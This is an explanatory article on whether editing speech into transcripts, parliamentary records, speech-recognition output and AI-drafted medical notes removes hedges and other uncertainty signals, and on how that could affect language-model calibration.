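# Whether polishing speech into prose strips uncertainty signals from training data

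## How speakers and writers show doubt, and how their words reach a model

People show how sure they are by adding "I think" or "may" to a claim, by naming their source and, in speech, by pausing, stumbling and starting again. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, much of which has already been reworked. Typists turn recordings into transcripts, reporters turn interviews into articles, and other language models turn rough web pages into smooth prose. This reworking may remove signs of doubt. If so, a model trained on the results might sound surer than it should, or become worse at distinguishing answers it is likely to get right from those it is not.

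An uncertainty signal is anything in speech or text that shows the audience how sure the source is. In a fictional case, a reporter asks a biologist why the fish in a reservoir died, and the biologist answers aloud. The table shows that answer in four successive written forms and lists the uncertainty signals lost at each step.

| Form | Text | Signals that go at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Strict transcript | "Um, I think it was— it was probably the heat. The water got, uh, kind of warm in June— no, July, and that may have, um, taken the oxygen down. But I only saw the— the two readings, you know, so I could be wrong." | Tone of voice; the length of the pauses |
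| Clean transcript | "I think it was probably the heat. The water got warm in July, and that may have taken the oxygen down. But I only saw the two readings, so I could be wrong." | "um", "uh", the restarts, the slip over the month, "kind of" |
| Edited paragraph | "The heat probably killed the fish, the biologist said. The water warmed in July and lost oxygen, as two readings showed." | "I think", "may have", "only", "I could be wrong" |
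| One-line summary | "July heat killed the reservoir's fish." | "probably", "the biologist said", the two readings |

All four versions give heat as the cause, and the last may well be true. Expressed certainty, which is how sure a text sounds whether or not its claim is true, rises from row to row. The summary is a case of certainty inflation, meaning a rewrite that sounds surer than its source. (Certainty deflation is the opposite, as when an editor adds a "reportedly" that the source never used.) Deleting words was enough to make the summary sound surer, without adding "clearly" or "definitely". The inflation in the edited paragraph is harder to notice, because the biologist mentioned the two readings as a reason for caution and the editor presented them as proof.

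### Hedges, boosters and disfluencies

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "I think" or "suggests". *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) traces the term to the linguist George Lakoff, who used it for "words whose job it is to make things more or less fuzzy". A booster, such as "clearly", "proves" or "I'm certain", raises that commitment. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) calls sentences with neither plain statements, and illustrates the range with three answers about the capital of Mauritania: "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott". Plain statements matter most here because they are what remains when an editor deletes a hedge.

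Hedges can express doubt, but they also serve other purposes. According to Hyland, academics write "X may cause Y" partly because that is the actual state of knowledge, but also to limit the damage to their reputation if the claim proves wrong and to show respect to colleagues who have yet to accept it. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that speakers may also hedge out of politeness to a manager or a teacher. The same word can stand for quite different probabilities depending on who says it and about what. The biologist's "I think" could mean "I'd put it at 70%", or it could just be politeness.

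Disfluencies are features of speech: filled pauses ("um"), repetitions, false starts and self-corrections such as "he went I mean she went", an example from *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025). They often appear when a speaker is struggling to plan the next words, which is not quite the same as doubting the claim. In *Disfluencies in Public and Private Speech*, Verdonik, Rupnik and Ljubešić (2025) review another argument, that speakers use disfluencies to coordinate with listeners, for example to mark the start of an interaction or to warn that an unwelcome reply is coming. So an "um" is at best ambiguous evidence of uncertainty. Attributions ("the biologist said") and stated limits ("I only saw the two readings") are less ambiguous uncertainty signals.

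In principle, transcribers treat hedges differently from disfluencies. Chang (2026), in *What "Verbatim" Actually Means*, distinguishes strict verbatim, clean verbatim and edited transcription, and the first three rows of the table follow that order. A clean transcript omits fillers, repetitions and false starts. In one set of instructions for transcribers, *verbatim clean vs strict*, the example sentence loses its "uh", "um" and restarts but keeps "I think".

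Fillers and hedges overlap, however. The transcription service GoTranscript lists "kind of" and "sort of" as filler words alongside "um", in guidelines reproduced by birdlab (2020), a blog hosted by Virginia Commonwealth University. A typist who deletes everything on that list deletes some hedges, which is why "kind of" is missing from the biologist's answer. The Baylor University Institute for Oral History's *Style Guide* (2018) removes less. It limits what it calls crutch words to two per occurrence per page, but requires typists to keep an "uh" that serves as a significant pause and aims for a "middle course" on false starts.

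Automatic speech recognisers often leave out disfluencies by design to make the output easier to read, although many now let the user choose whether to keep them. Even a verbatim transcript loses tone and timing, so *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (Züfle, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) treats audio, disfluent text and fluent text as separate conditions. Fluent text loses the disfluencies as well.

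### From text to model

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge corpus. The objective rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If the corpus contains the biologist's clean transcript, the model is trained to predict "probably" after "I think it was", but if it contains only the one-line summary, the model is trained to predict the claim without those hedges.

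A language model may have written some of that corpus. In synthetic rewriting, developers have one model restate existing documents and train another on the result. After pretraining, post-training turns the pretrained ("base") model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences between rival answers, or rewards. Many assistants write out their reasoning before they reply. Researchers use the term "epistemic verbalization" for a model's expressions of doubt in that reasoning, with words such as "wait", "maybe" or "perhaps".

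Hedges in the corpus matter partly because a model's statement about its own confidence is also generated text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do.

### Calibration, and three things it can mean

Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident, and if 95 are, it is underconfident. Formally, perfect calibration requires

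$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Since nobody has infinitely many answers to check, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

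Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and gets 80 right, then another 100 at 95% confidence and gets 75 right. Accuracy matches confidence in the first bin and falls 0.20 short of it in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

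A model can have a low ECE and still give confidences that don't help users decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. A different measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its score while its calibration gets worse. Polishing might hurt calibration by making every claim sound slightly surer, or it might hurt AUROC by reducing the difference between sure and unsure claims.

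A more basic problem is that "confidence" is ambiguous. It can mean the probabilities the model computes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "C" is the model's confidence in option C. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might put 50% on "Paris", 20% on "It's Paris" and 10% on "The capital of France is Paris" (invented figures). These strings give the same answer and total 80%, but the most likely one has a probability of only 50%.

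Confidence can also apply to a whole answer, however it is phrased. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling many replies to the same question and grouping them by meaning. If 80 of 100 replies mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 80%. They then check whether these confidence levels match the rate of correct answers across a set of questions. They call this match semantic calibration, and a model can have it without expressing any doubt in its replies.

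Users see the model's wording, and linguistic calibration is agreement between the confidence that wording conveys and how often the model is right. Both "I'm 80% sure" and "probably" count, because both are text. Scoring linguistic calibration takes an extra step, since someone has to decide how much confidence "probably" conveys. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, ask native speakers for a lower and an upper bound on the confidence that each expression conveys, and fit a probability distribution to the replies. They argue that a single number would misrepresent how vaguely people understand hedges. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) likewise defines linguistic confidence as a distribution over the probabilities that readers perceive.

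Researchers can also compare a model's wording with the model's own confidence instead of with the truth. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls a match between the two faithful calibration, and scores it as one minus the average gap between how decisive each sentence sounds and how confident the model is in it. A one-sentence answer that sounds 95% sure, from a model whose internal confidence is 60%, scores 0.65. Of these measures, this one is the closest to candour. An overconfident model can still score well if its wording matches its confidence. A model can also have well-calibrated internal confidence that its prose doesn't show. Polishing could plausibly contribute to this, because training on a corpus without hedges might change how a model talks and leave the probabilities it computes over answers much as they were.

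### The four links

The claim that polished text makes models overconfident is four claims in a row:

1. Uncertainty signals carry information about how likely a claim is to be true.
2. Polishing removes them.
3. Polished text makes up much of the training data.
4. Models that train on it become less calibrated, or less candid about what they do not know.

Each link is a matter of degree and can fail. If each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 41% chance.

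The first link fails if people hedge mainly out of habit, courtesy or self-protection, because an editor who cuts the hedges is then removing noise. Comparisons of speech with its written record can help test this if they check how well listeners or readers can still judge the speaker's certainty after editing, rather than only counting the missing "um"s.

Three kinds of evidence help show whether polishing removes signs of doubt, and each has a different weakness. Comparisons of recordings with transcripts show what typists and speech recognisers drop, but a transcript can lose every filler and keep every "may", as the biologist's nearly did. Analyses of published text can compare a scientific paper with its press release and the news story, but these differ in length, purpose and readership as well as in polish. In rewriting experiments, a researcher gives a person or a model a hedged sentence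 and examines the rewrite. These experiments are better controlled because the source is known exactly, but the instructions and sentences may not resemble those that a transcription service or a data pipeline handles.

Estimating how much training data has been polished requires descriptions of corpora that report how much of the text is rewritten, from what sources, and with what instructions. The effect on uncertainty signals also depends on whether the original documents stay in the corpus beside their polished versions, and whether the originals contained many hedges. Product pages usually contain few, so a model's rewrite of one is weak evidence about whether phrases like "I could be wrong" survive polishing.

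The last link is causal, so it is the hardest to establish. Researchers can use theory to predict what a language model should learn from a corpus whose hedges have been removed, and they can test that prediction with training experiments. Ideally, they would train two copies of a model on the same documents, one with the hedges and one without, and then measure computed probabilities, whole-answer confidence and wording separately. Observing that chatbots sound too sure is weak evidence for this link. Ulmer and colleagues discuss pretraining data, example answers and human preferences as separate sources of bias in how models express uncertainty, and the last two enter only in post-training. An assistant could have learned from a corpus full of careful hedges and still have picked up its confident manner in post-training.

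## Comparisons of speech with its edited transcript

Deleting "um" from a transcript removes information about certainty only if speakers hesitate more when they know less. Psychologists tested this in the early 1990s with general-knowledge questions.

### What hesitation reveals

Smith and Clark (1993) asked people factual questions aloud and recorded their replies. The same people then rated their "feeling of knowing" for each question, meaning how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer if they saw it, and took a recognition test. When their feeling of knowing was weaker, people took longer to answer, said "uh" and "um" more often, and more often ended with the rising tone of a question. But when they said "I don't know", a longer delay tended to go with a stronger feeling of knowing.

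Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners pick up on these cues. Their first experiment repeated Smith and Clark's and supplied new recorded replies. In the second, other people heard those replies and judged how likely each speaker was to know the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to slow answers and to answers with a rising tone, and higher ratings to a slow "I don't know". Slow answers might differ from quick ones in other ways, so for the third experiment Brennan and Williams edited the recordings to vary the delay between one second and five. The longer delay lowered the ratings for answers, as did an "um" or "uh" in the pause, compared with silence. Both raised the ratings for "I don't know". Listeners showed no sign of treating "um" and "uh" differently.

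The reversal means that cleaning up speech does not always make people sound surer. Cutting the pause before an answer makes the speaker sound surer, but cutting the pause before "I don't know" makes the speaker sound more ignorant. In both cases the audience becomes worse at telling people who nearly know from people who don't. This is a loss of ranking, which AUROC measures in a model, and it can happen without shifting apparent certainty in one direction.

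A quiz is also a good place to look for this effect. The answer is usually a word or two, so the speaker has almost no sentence to plan, and a delay mostly reflects the search through memory. In conversation, as Barr notes in *Trouble in Mind*, the speaker may also be searching for a word or planning a complex sentence, and listeners seem to know this. According to *The Role of Fillers* (2010), a disfluency can lead listeners to expect a change of topic, or a reference to something new or hard to describe, and can affect how certain and how honest they think the speaker is. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) treat "uh" and "um" as words that speakers use on purpose to comment on the progress of their own speech. Even on that view, "um" signals a delay, and the listener still has to guess the reason for it.

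An "um" can be a sign of doubt even if most "um"s come before claims the speaker is sure of. As an invented example, suppose a speaker doubts 20% of her claims, and says "um" before half of those and a quarter of the others. She then doubts 33% of the claims that follow an "um", compared with 14% of the rest.

### What parliamentary editors remove

Parliaments face the same choices as commercial transcription services and document them better. The British Parliament's website describes Hansard, its official report of debates, as a "substantially verbatim" record with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. The wording goes back to a parliamentary committee of 1893. According to Alexander (2023), in *Speech in the British Hansard*, the committee also wanted a report that "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech", and reporters still follow its formula. They may therefore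 cut a hedge only if it expresses no doubt, and they have to judge whether it does.

Alexander, a linguist who informally shadowed Hansard reporters over seven years, says they remove hesitations, false starts, stutters, fillers such as "I mean", and many adverbs such as "actually" and "really". They commonly cut "I think" and "I believe" where the phrase adds nothing, but take care to keep hedges that report what the speaker perceived. On this description, they would probably cut "I think" from "I think we should support the bill" but keep it in "I think I saw him at the meeting". Reporters can spend a fair amount of time on difficult cases and often consult colleagues. Alexander offers these as initial observations, without counts, so they show that reporters remove "I think" but not how often they do so or how often they misjudge whether to.

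Most of the available counts are of words in general. *Formulaic Forms of Address as (Im)politeness Markers in Prime Minister's Questions* (Bonsignori and Filmer, 2023) reports that Mollin (2007), whose comparison of Hansard with recordings is often cited, found 18% fewer words in the official version. Bonsignori and Filmer made their own comparison for exchanges between two prime ministers and the leaders of the opposition, and Cucchi (2012), in *Dialogic features in EU non-native parliamentary debates*, made one for speeches in non-native English from 13 sittings of the European Parliament. Both studies found smaller reductions than Mollin.

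| Speeches compared | Words in the recording | Words in the official record | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2006 | about 75,000 | about 69,000 | about 8% |
| Thatcher and Kinnock, 1989–90 | 15,327 | 14,763 | 3.7% |
| May and Corbyn, 2018–19 | 60,887 | 59,225 | 2.7% |

The differences are probably due partly to method. Bonsignori and Filmer corrected Hansard's text against the video, which may leave more of the official wording in place than typing from scratch. Leaders also prepare for Prime Minister's Questions, so they may stumble less than a backbencher speaking late at night. An 18% loss of words doesn't mean an 18% loss of hedges, because the figures are net of words Hansard adds, such as an MP's name after "my hon. Friend", and because Hansard also shortens phrases that express no doubt, such as "National Health Service" to "NHS".

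Cucchi found that the European Parliament's reports contain fewer instances of "I think", "well", "you know" and hedges such as "a little bit" than the speeches do, but also fewer of "of course", "indeed" and "definitely". Alexander describes a similar pattern in Britain, where editors often drop intensifying adverbs. Editors therefore remove boosters along with hedges, which moves both kinds of sentence towards a plain statement. A speaker who said "I think it's safe" and one who said "it's definitely safe" could both appear in the record as saying "it is safe". The first edit inflates certainty and the second deflates it, so the average level of certainty might hardly change even though readers lose the contrast between the two speakers.

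Other edits change how sure a speaker sounds without changing a hedge or a booster. Bonsignori and Filmer found that where Neil Kinnock had asked a question beginning "Doesn't the Prime Minister", Hansard printed "Does the Prime Minister". The negative form implies that the questioner expects a yes, while the printed form doesn't. They also report that modal verbs often change for no clear reason. Such changes could affect how certain a claim sounds if they involved "may" or "might", but their example is a request in which Jeremy Corbyn's "could" became "will", which makes him sound less polite but no surer of a fact.

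Cribb and Rochford (2018), in *The Transcription and Representation of Spoken Political Discourse*, also compared Hansard's transcript of Prime Minister's Questions with the audio. They looked at wording, grammar, features of delivery and interruptions from the chamber, and concluded that Hansard does what it purports to do but needs supplementing. In Coventry University's *More modern method needed to record parliamentary debate, research suggests* (2018), they called for easy access to the audio alongside the text. Rochford gave the example of omitted shouts of agreement or dismay, which can alter the meaning of a remark. Audible disbelief is also a sort of uncertainty signal, though it comes from the audience rather than the speaker.

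Permission to correct "obvious mistakes" may matter more than the loss of "um". In 1929 a member of the House of Commons complained about a minister who said he had "altered what I actually did say into what I ought to have said". Another member had asked follow-up questions based on the minister's wrong figures, and looked foolish in print because the transcript now gave the right ones. The Speaker ruled that members could correct errors in their speeches. A reader of the corrected transcript could not tell that the minister had originally got the figures wrong, and so would miss a fairly good reason to doubt his command of them.

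Voutilainen (2023), in *Written representation of spoken interaction in the official parliamentary transcripts*, explains that the Finnish parliament's editors correct slips of the tongue but leave errors that clearly stem from wrong or incomplete information, because those are the speaker's responsibility. For example, they change "air-conditioning change", an easy slip to make in Finnish, to "climate change". Voutilainen concedes that a wrong figure is harder to classify. The editors also delete self-corrections. In one example, a member looking for the word for unemployment benefits starts it twice, says "employing benefits", and then finds the right term, but the official record includes only the right term.

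Lexical hedges survive better in Voutilainen's examples. One speaker says, with pauses and repeated words, that a usage rate will "probably" be lower this year. The record tidies the sentence but keeps "probably". Another speaker's "in my view" also survives. Voutilainen has edited these transcripts since 2010 and chose the examples to illustrate the office's practices, so they are better evidence of what the rules require than of how often editors follow them.

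### Speech recognition

Software now does much of the first pass of transcription. Finnish transcribers use speech recognition alongside a keyboard, and most captions on the web have no editor. A recogniser can drop fillers without anyone programming it to, because it learns from recordings paired with transcripts. If the people who wrote those transcripts left out "um", it learns to leave it out too. OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used recogniser from 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of audio with accompanying text from the internet, where tidy captions are common.

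The usual way of scoring recognisers can encourage the same habit. Word error rate compares the output with a reference transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Word error rate is $(S + D + I)/N$, where $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words and $N$ the length of the reference. If a speaker says "um I think it was it was probably the heat" and the clean reference reads "I think it was probably the heat", a recogniser that writes down every word has three extra words against a seven-word reference, an error rate of 43%. A second recogniser that leaves out the filler and the repetition has an error rate of zero. Against a strict transcript of ten words, the second recogniser would have an error rate of 30% and the first zero, so which system scores better depends on whether the reference was cleaned up.

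Some evaluations avoid this by ignoring fillers. The text-cleaning step that OpenAI used to score Whisper in English deletes "um", "uh" and "hmm" before the comparison, so the score doesn't reflect whether the recogniser kept them. Word error rate also gives hedges no special weight. Dropping "probably" from the example counts as one error in seven words, the same as dropping "the". Two recognisers with the same score could therefore differ a good deal in how many hedges they lose.

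Developers can also add a separate step that removes disfluencies from the recogniser's output. For a self-correction, such a system tries to identify the abandoned words, any editing phrase such as "I mean", and the replacement, and keeps only the replacement. "It warmed in June, I mean July" becomes "It warmed in July". This works well for recovering the intended sentence, which would help a search engine or a translation system, but it removes the sign that the speaker confused the months. The system can also delete part of a claim if it mistakes the "I mean" in "I mean what I say" for one that introduces a correction. Anyone who later works from the text, such as to write a news article or a medical note, has no access to what this step removed.

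### The case for cleaning

Keeping every "um" in a transcript can cause certainty deflation, making the speaker seem less certain than they sounded, so deleting one is not always a loss. Collins, Leonard-Clarke and O'Mahoney tested this in *'Um, er'* with an extract from an interview about gravitational-wave physics. Some of the hesitations were pauses for thought, and people who heard the recording took them that way. People judged the speaker to be much less certain when they read the typed version, with almost no overlap between the ratings for the two forms.

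The Finnish office reached the same view from practice. It warns in its manual that readers notice self-corrections and stuttering more than listeners do, and may take them for insecurity or incompetence. It therefore aims for text that seems no more and no less fluent to readers than the speech did to people in the chamber. By that standard, a clean transcript may well record how sure the speaker sounded more accurately than a verbatim one.

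This result is compatible with Brennan and Williams's finding that listeners hear doubt in hesitation, although the two seem to conflict. Brennan and Williams showed that listeners rank hesitant answers below prompt ones, while Collins and colleagues compared the overall impression that the same passage makes in sound and in print. Listeners can also use the length of the pause and the tone of voice, and Brennan and Williams found that both matter. A strict transcript keeps the word "um" but loses much of what made it informative, because a half-second "um" and a four-second one look identical on the page. Collins and colleagues used a single extract from a specialist interview, though, so the size of their effect might not carry over to other kinds of talk.

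*Understanding the role of transcription in evidential consistency of police interview records* (Richardson and colleagues, 2023) describes how prosecutors in England and Wales routinely present the written record of a suspect's interview in place of the recording, and how people in court read it out like a script. The suspect may sound evasive if the typist kept every "um", but if the typist removed them all, an answer that came after a long struggle may sound prompt and confident.

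The objection applies to hedges as well as fillers, because "I think" often has little to do with doubt. Cucchi classes it with "you know" and "of course" as a device for involving the audience, and argues that non-native speakers in the European Parliament use it skilfully for that purpose. Põldvere, Fuoli and Paradis (2016), in *A study of dialogic expansion and contraction in spoken discourse*, used recorded conversation and an experiment to show that speakers can use phrases such as "I think", "I suppose" and "I know" either to invite other opinions or to fend them off, depending on factors such as the speaker's status, the intonation and the words nearby. A chairman who says "I think we've heard enough", for example, is ending the discussion rather than estimating a probability. Intonation is one reason O'Grady (2017), in *"I think" in political speech*, studied how politicians pronounce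 the phrase in debates. It is also one reason nobody can reliably tell from the written words alone which uses express doubt.

Hansard reporters hear the debate, so they are better placed to tell real doubt from habit. If they do it well, the edited record could mark doubt more clearly than the speech did. Suppose a member says "I think" 100 times, 40 times out of doubt and 60 out of habit (invented figures again). A careful reporter cuts 50 of the habitual ones and, by mistake, 5 of the doubtful ones. Of the 45 left, 35 mark doubt, so the share has risen from 40% to 78%. A less careful typist who deletes every second "I think" leaves 50, and the share stays at 40%. The reporter has turned 5 doubtful claims into plain statements and the typist 20, but counting the remaining "I think"s would make the two records look almost equally damaged.

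Linguists who compare Hansard with speech mostly count forms, because they want to know whether the record is a reliable sample of spoken English. *Off the record* (Shaw, 2018) concludes that whether official reports are suitable depends on the kind of analysis. The focus on counting forms weakens these comparisons as evidence that polishing strips uncertainty. Ratings like those Collins and colleagues collected would show better whether doubt survives.

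### From transcripts to training data

Some of this material reaches language models. The Pile, a public training corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, includes proceedings of the European Parliament and YouTube subtitles. But parliamentary records are a small part of training data. Alexander puts the Hansard Corpus, which covers 1803 to 2005, at 1.6 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the whole corpus would be roughly 0.01% of that. If edited speech affects models, it must do so mainly through interviews, podcasts, lectures and captions, whose editors follow looser rules than Hansard's or no rules at all.

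The amount of editing varies within a single archive. Before 1909, Hansard drew heavily on newspaper reports and put most speeches in the third person. An 1888 contract allowed the publisher to cut any speech to a third of its length. In an 1819 report, a baronet "said he should think it unnecessary" to make a speech, so third-person reporting could preserve a hedge, though the words may be the reporter's own. *Salient differences between Australian oral parliamentary discourse and its official written records* (Kotze and colleagues, 2023) compares recordings from 1946 to 2015 with the official record. The record was less informal than the speech and had fewer traces of speakers planning aloud, but the gap narrowed over the period. Voutilainen describes the same trend in Finland and suggests that online video has made it easy for anyone to check the transcript against the original. A rate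 of loss measured on one decade's debates therefore can't be applied to a corpus that mixes transcripts from several decades.

The effect of clean transcripts on training data also depends on what would replace them. A model trained only on text has no access to the pauses in speech, and without a clean transcript it would not necessarily get another text that kept what the editor removed. Developers who left out clean transcripts would probably use ordinary written prose instead, which also lacks "um"s and may have fewer "I think"s. Adding clean transcripts could therefore increase the number of hedges in the training data, even though each transcript has fewer hedges than the original speech. Polishing is a greater concern when an editor turns the transcript into something else, such as an article or a summary, because an editor who never heard the speaker may remove the "probably" that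 the Finnish editors kept.

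## AI-drafted medical notes and the doctors who correct them

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical consultation and uses a language model to draft the doctor's note from a transcript. The doctor, who was in the room, then corrects the draft. Scribes are already common. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) cites a survey of 598 British general practitioners in which 40% said they used one. At the American health system Kaiser Permanente, 7,260 physicians used them in more than 2.5 million consultations over 14 months. Medical notes are confidential, so few are likely to reach public training corpora. They matter here mainly as evidence on whether expressions of doubt are kept when a machine turns speech into prose.

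### From the consultation to the signed note

Products differ, but Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes a sequence that most of them share:

1. A phone, tablet or laptop records the sound in the room.
2. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words and tries to work out who said what.
3. A language model writes a draft from the transcript, following instructions about the format of the note.
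4. The clinician reads the draft and edits it.
5. The clinician signs the note and takes responsibility for it.

Each step uses only the previous step's output, so a pause missing from the transcript can't affect the draft. Kuhn lists "overstated certainty" among the errors that can arise at the drafting step. Mistakes about who is speaking can have a similar effect, because a doctor's question may end up in the note as something the patient reported.

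In 2026, Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh reviewed 27 articles on AI scribes, 13 of them empirical. They concluded that scribes favour clinical facts over the patient's own account and miss gestures, facial expressions and emotional state. Silence, which can signal hesitation, does not appear in the transcript. According to Medical Economics, they also cite a study to support the claims that sounds such as "um", "uh-huh" and "hmm" carry information about uncertainty and that speech recognisers often garble or omit them. The reviewers acknowledge that their account of the risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces.

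The study they cite is probably Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023), *"Mm-hm," "Uh-uh"*, which tested something narrower. The researchers took transcripts of 36 primary care visits, had two people read them aloud in a studio, and ran the recordings through speech recognisers that Google and Amazon had tailored to clinical conversation. Google's recogniser got 12% of ordinary words wrong and Amazon's 13%, but the error rates for common sounds like "mm-hm" and "um" were 41% for Google's and 57% for Amazon's. Only 76 of the 3,284 such sounds in the transcripts conveyed clinically relevant information, but Google's recogniser got 72 of those wrong and Amazon's 75.

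All 76 were answers that meant yes or no. Losing an "mm-hm" that answers a question about allergies could be dangerous, but it doesn't remove a sign of doubt. Some errors may even preserve the answer, since Google's most common one was to write "um-hum" for "mm-hm", which many readers would still take as a yes. Tran and colleagues classed 2,047 of the sounds as fillers and disfluencies, which they describe as generally having no real meaning. Their recordings couldn't have shown whether signs of hesitation survive, because someone who reads "um" from a script isn't hesitating. The study shows that recognisers from 2021 handled these sounds badly, but it doesn't show how much evidence of doubt was lost as a result.

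### What clinicians change in the drafts

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares AI drafts with signed notes from University of California outpatient clinics, which began piloting products from two unnamed vendors in late 2023. Excluding incomplete records left 62,811 pairs of note sections, 47,403 from Vendor A and 15,408 from Vendor B.

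The researchers measured hedging by merging two existing lists into one of 536 terms. Three reviewers marked 386 of the terms as expressing uncertainty ("likely", "maybe"), 46 as expressing certainty ("definitely", "always") and 104 as neutral. The counts of "hedging" therefore include some terms that express certainty. Software then matched each sentence of the draft with the most similar sentence of the signed note. If the two sentences were similar but not identical, it treated the pair as a replacement and identified the words that had changed. The main comparison covers only those words.

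In 4,803 sections, clinicians replaced wording that had no hedging terms with wording that had some. In 3,135, they did the reverse. Another 1,953 sections had hedging terms both before and after the edits, and the remaining 84% had none before or after.

Zhou and colleagues also scored each section for direction, based on which terms the clinician had added and removed. Of the 6,568 sections with such changes, 3,440 (52%) moved towards uncertainty and 2,516 (38%) towards certainty, while the rest showed no net change. Edits to both vendors' drafts leaned towards uncertainty, with an average score of 0.20 for Vendor A and 0.34 for Vendor B. Dermatologists' edits moved furthest towards uncertainty, but those of urologists and endocrinologists moved towards certainty on average.

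These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the clinicians also made the text longer. The preprint gives average word counts, from which the density of hedging terms follows:

| Replaced wording | In the draft | In the signed note |
|---|---|---|
| Words (average per section × 62,811) | about 239,000 | about 342,000 |
| Hedging terms | 6,990 | 10,381 |
| Hedging terms per 100 words | 2.9 | 3.0 |

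The number of hedging terms rose by 49% and the number of words by 43%, so the clinicians' text had only slightly more hedging per word than the draft. Much of the increase could come from doctors adding detail, because the list includes "or" and "if", which doctors often use when they add symptoms or a follow-up plan. The direction score has the same problem. Terms of uncertainty outnumber terms of certainty on the list by about eight to one, so longer text will tend to score as more uncertain whatever it is about.

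Swaps of one term for another are better evidence, since they don't depend on length. Clinicians most often changed "likely" to "possibly", with 71 cases, and they changed "likely" to "possible" another 20 times. Neither reverse swap is among the ten most common, so each happened at most 19 times. Clinicians did lean towards doubt in these swaps, but only slightly, given that there were 62,811 sections. Eight of the ten most common swaps involve "or" or "if" and may have little to do with certainty. The score for direction probably misses the swap from "likely" to "possibly", because "likely" counts as a term of uncertainty, and if "possibly" does too, exchanging them doesn't change the total.

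Clinicians also replaced fewer sentences (52,542) than they deleted (216,199) or inserted (165,939). A sentence that a doctor completely rewrote would count as one deletion and one insertion, so the main comparison leaves out the heaviest rewriting. The inserted text contained 77,981 hedging terms, again about 3 per 100 words. Zhou and colleagues reasonably did not compare these with the deleted sentences, because doctors delete text for many reasons, including repetition. They also note that they did not adjust for which specialties used which vendor.

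Members of the same group had people read the edits in a smaller sample, which avoids the trouble with "or" and "if". In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 713 edits from 200 notes. Only 29 edits (4.1%) changed how certain a statement was, compared with 40% that concerned tests, procedures and orders. In the paper's examples, clinicians mostly softened the draft, such as by changing "due to" to "likely due to" and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease". The coders agreed only moderately well, but their reading and the word swaps both suggest that clinicians seldom change the certainty of a draft and tend to lower it when they do.

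Clinicians also remove uncertainty signals, particularly the patient's. Guo and colleagues found that they cut or rewrote phrases such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition" and added facts they could verify, such as the patient's current dose of thyroid medication. A later reader won't learn that the patient had a theory about her symptoms or how firmly she held it. The edit doesn't inflate certainty, though, because it removes the claim along with the "she believes".

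### Whether the doubt was in the conversation

When a doctor adds "likely" to a draft, the edit shows that the doctor found the draft too certain, but not that anyone said "likely" during the visit. The scribe may have dropped the word, the doctor may never have said it, or a test result may have arrived after the patient left.

Interviews suggest that AI scribes sometimes remove hedges that doctors say aloud, and sometimes state a diagnosis as fact when the doctor leaves the doubt unspoken. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, spoke to 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used a scribe made by the company Abridge. One complained, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another said that the draft presents a diagnosis as confirmed unless the doctor says aloud that the tests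 are meant to confirm it. Doctors may leave this doubt unspoken because ordering a test seems to make it obvious. In both cases the doctor would add "possible" to the note, so comparing drafts with signed notes wouldn't distinguish the two problems. The interviewers had shown participants examples of edits to certainty, so the interviews can't establish how common either problem is.

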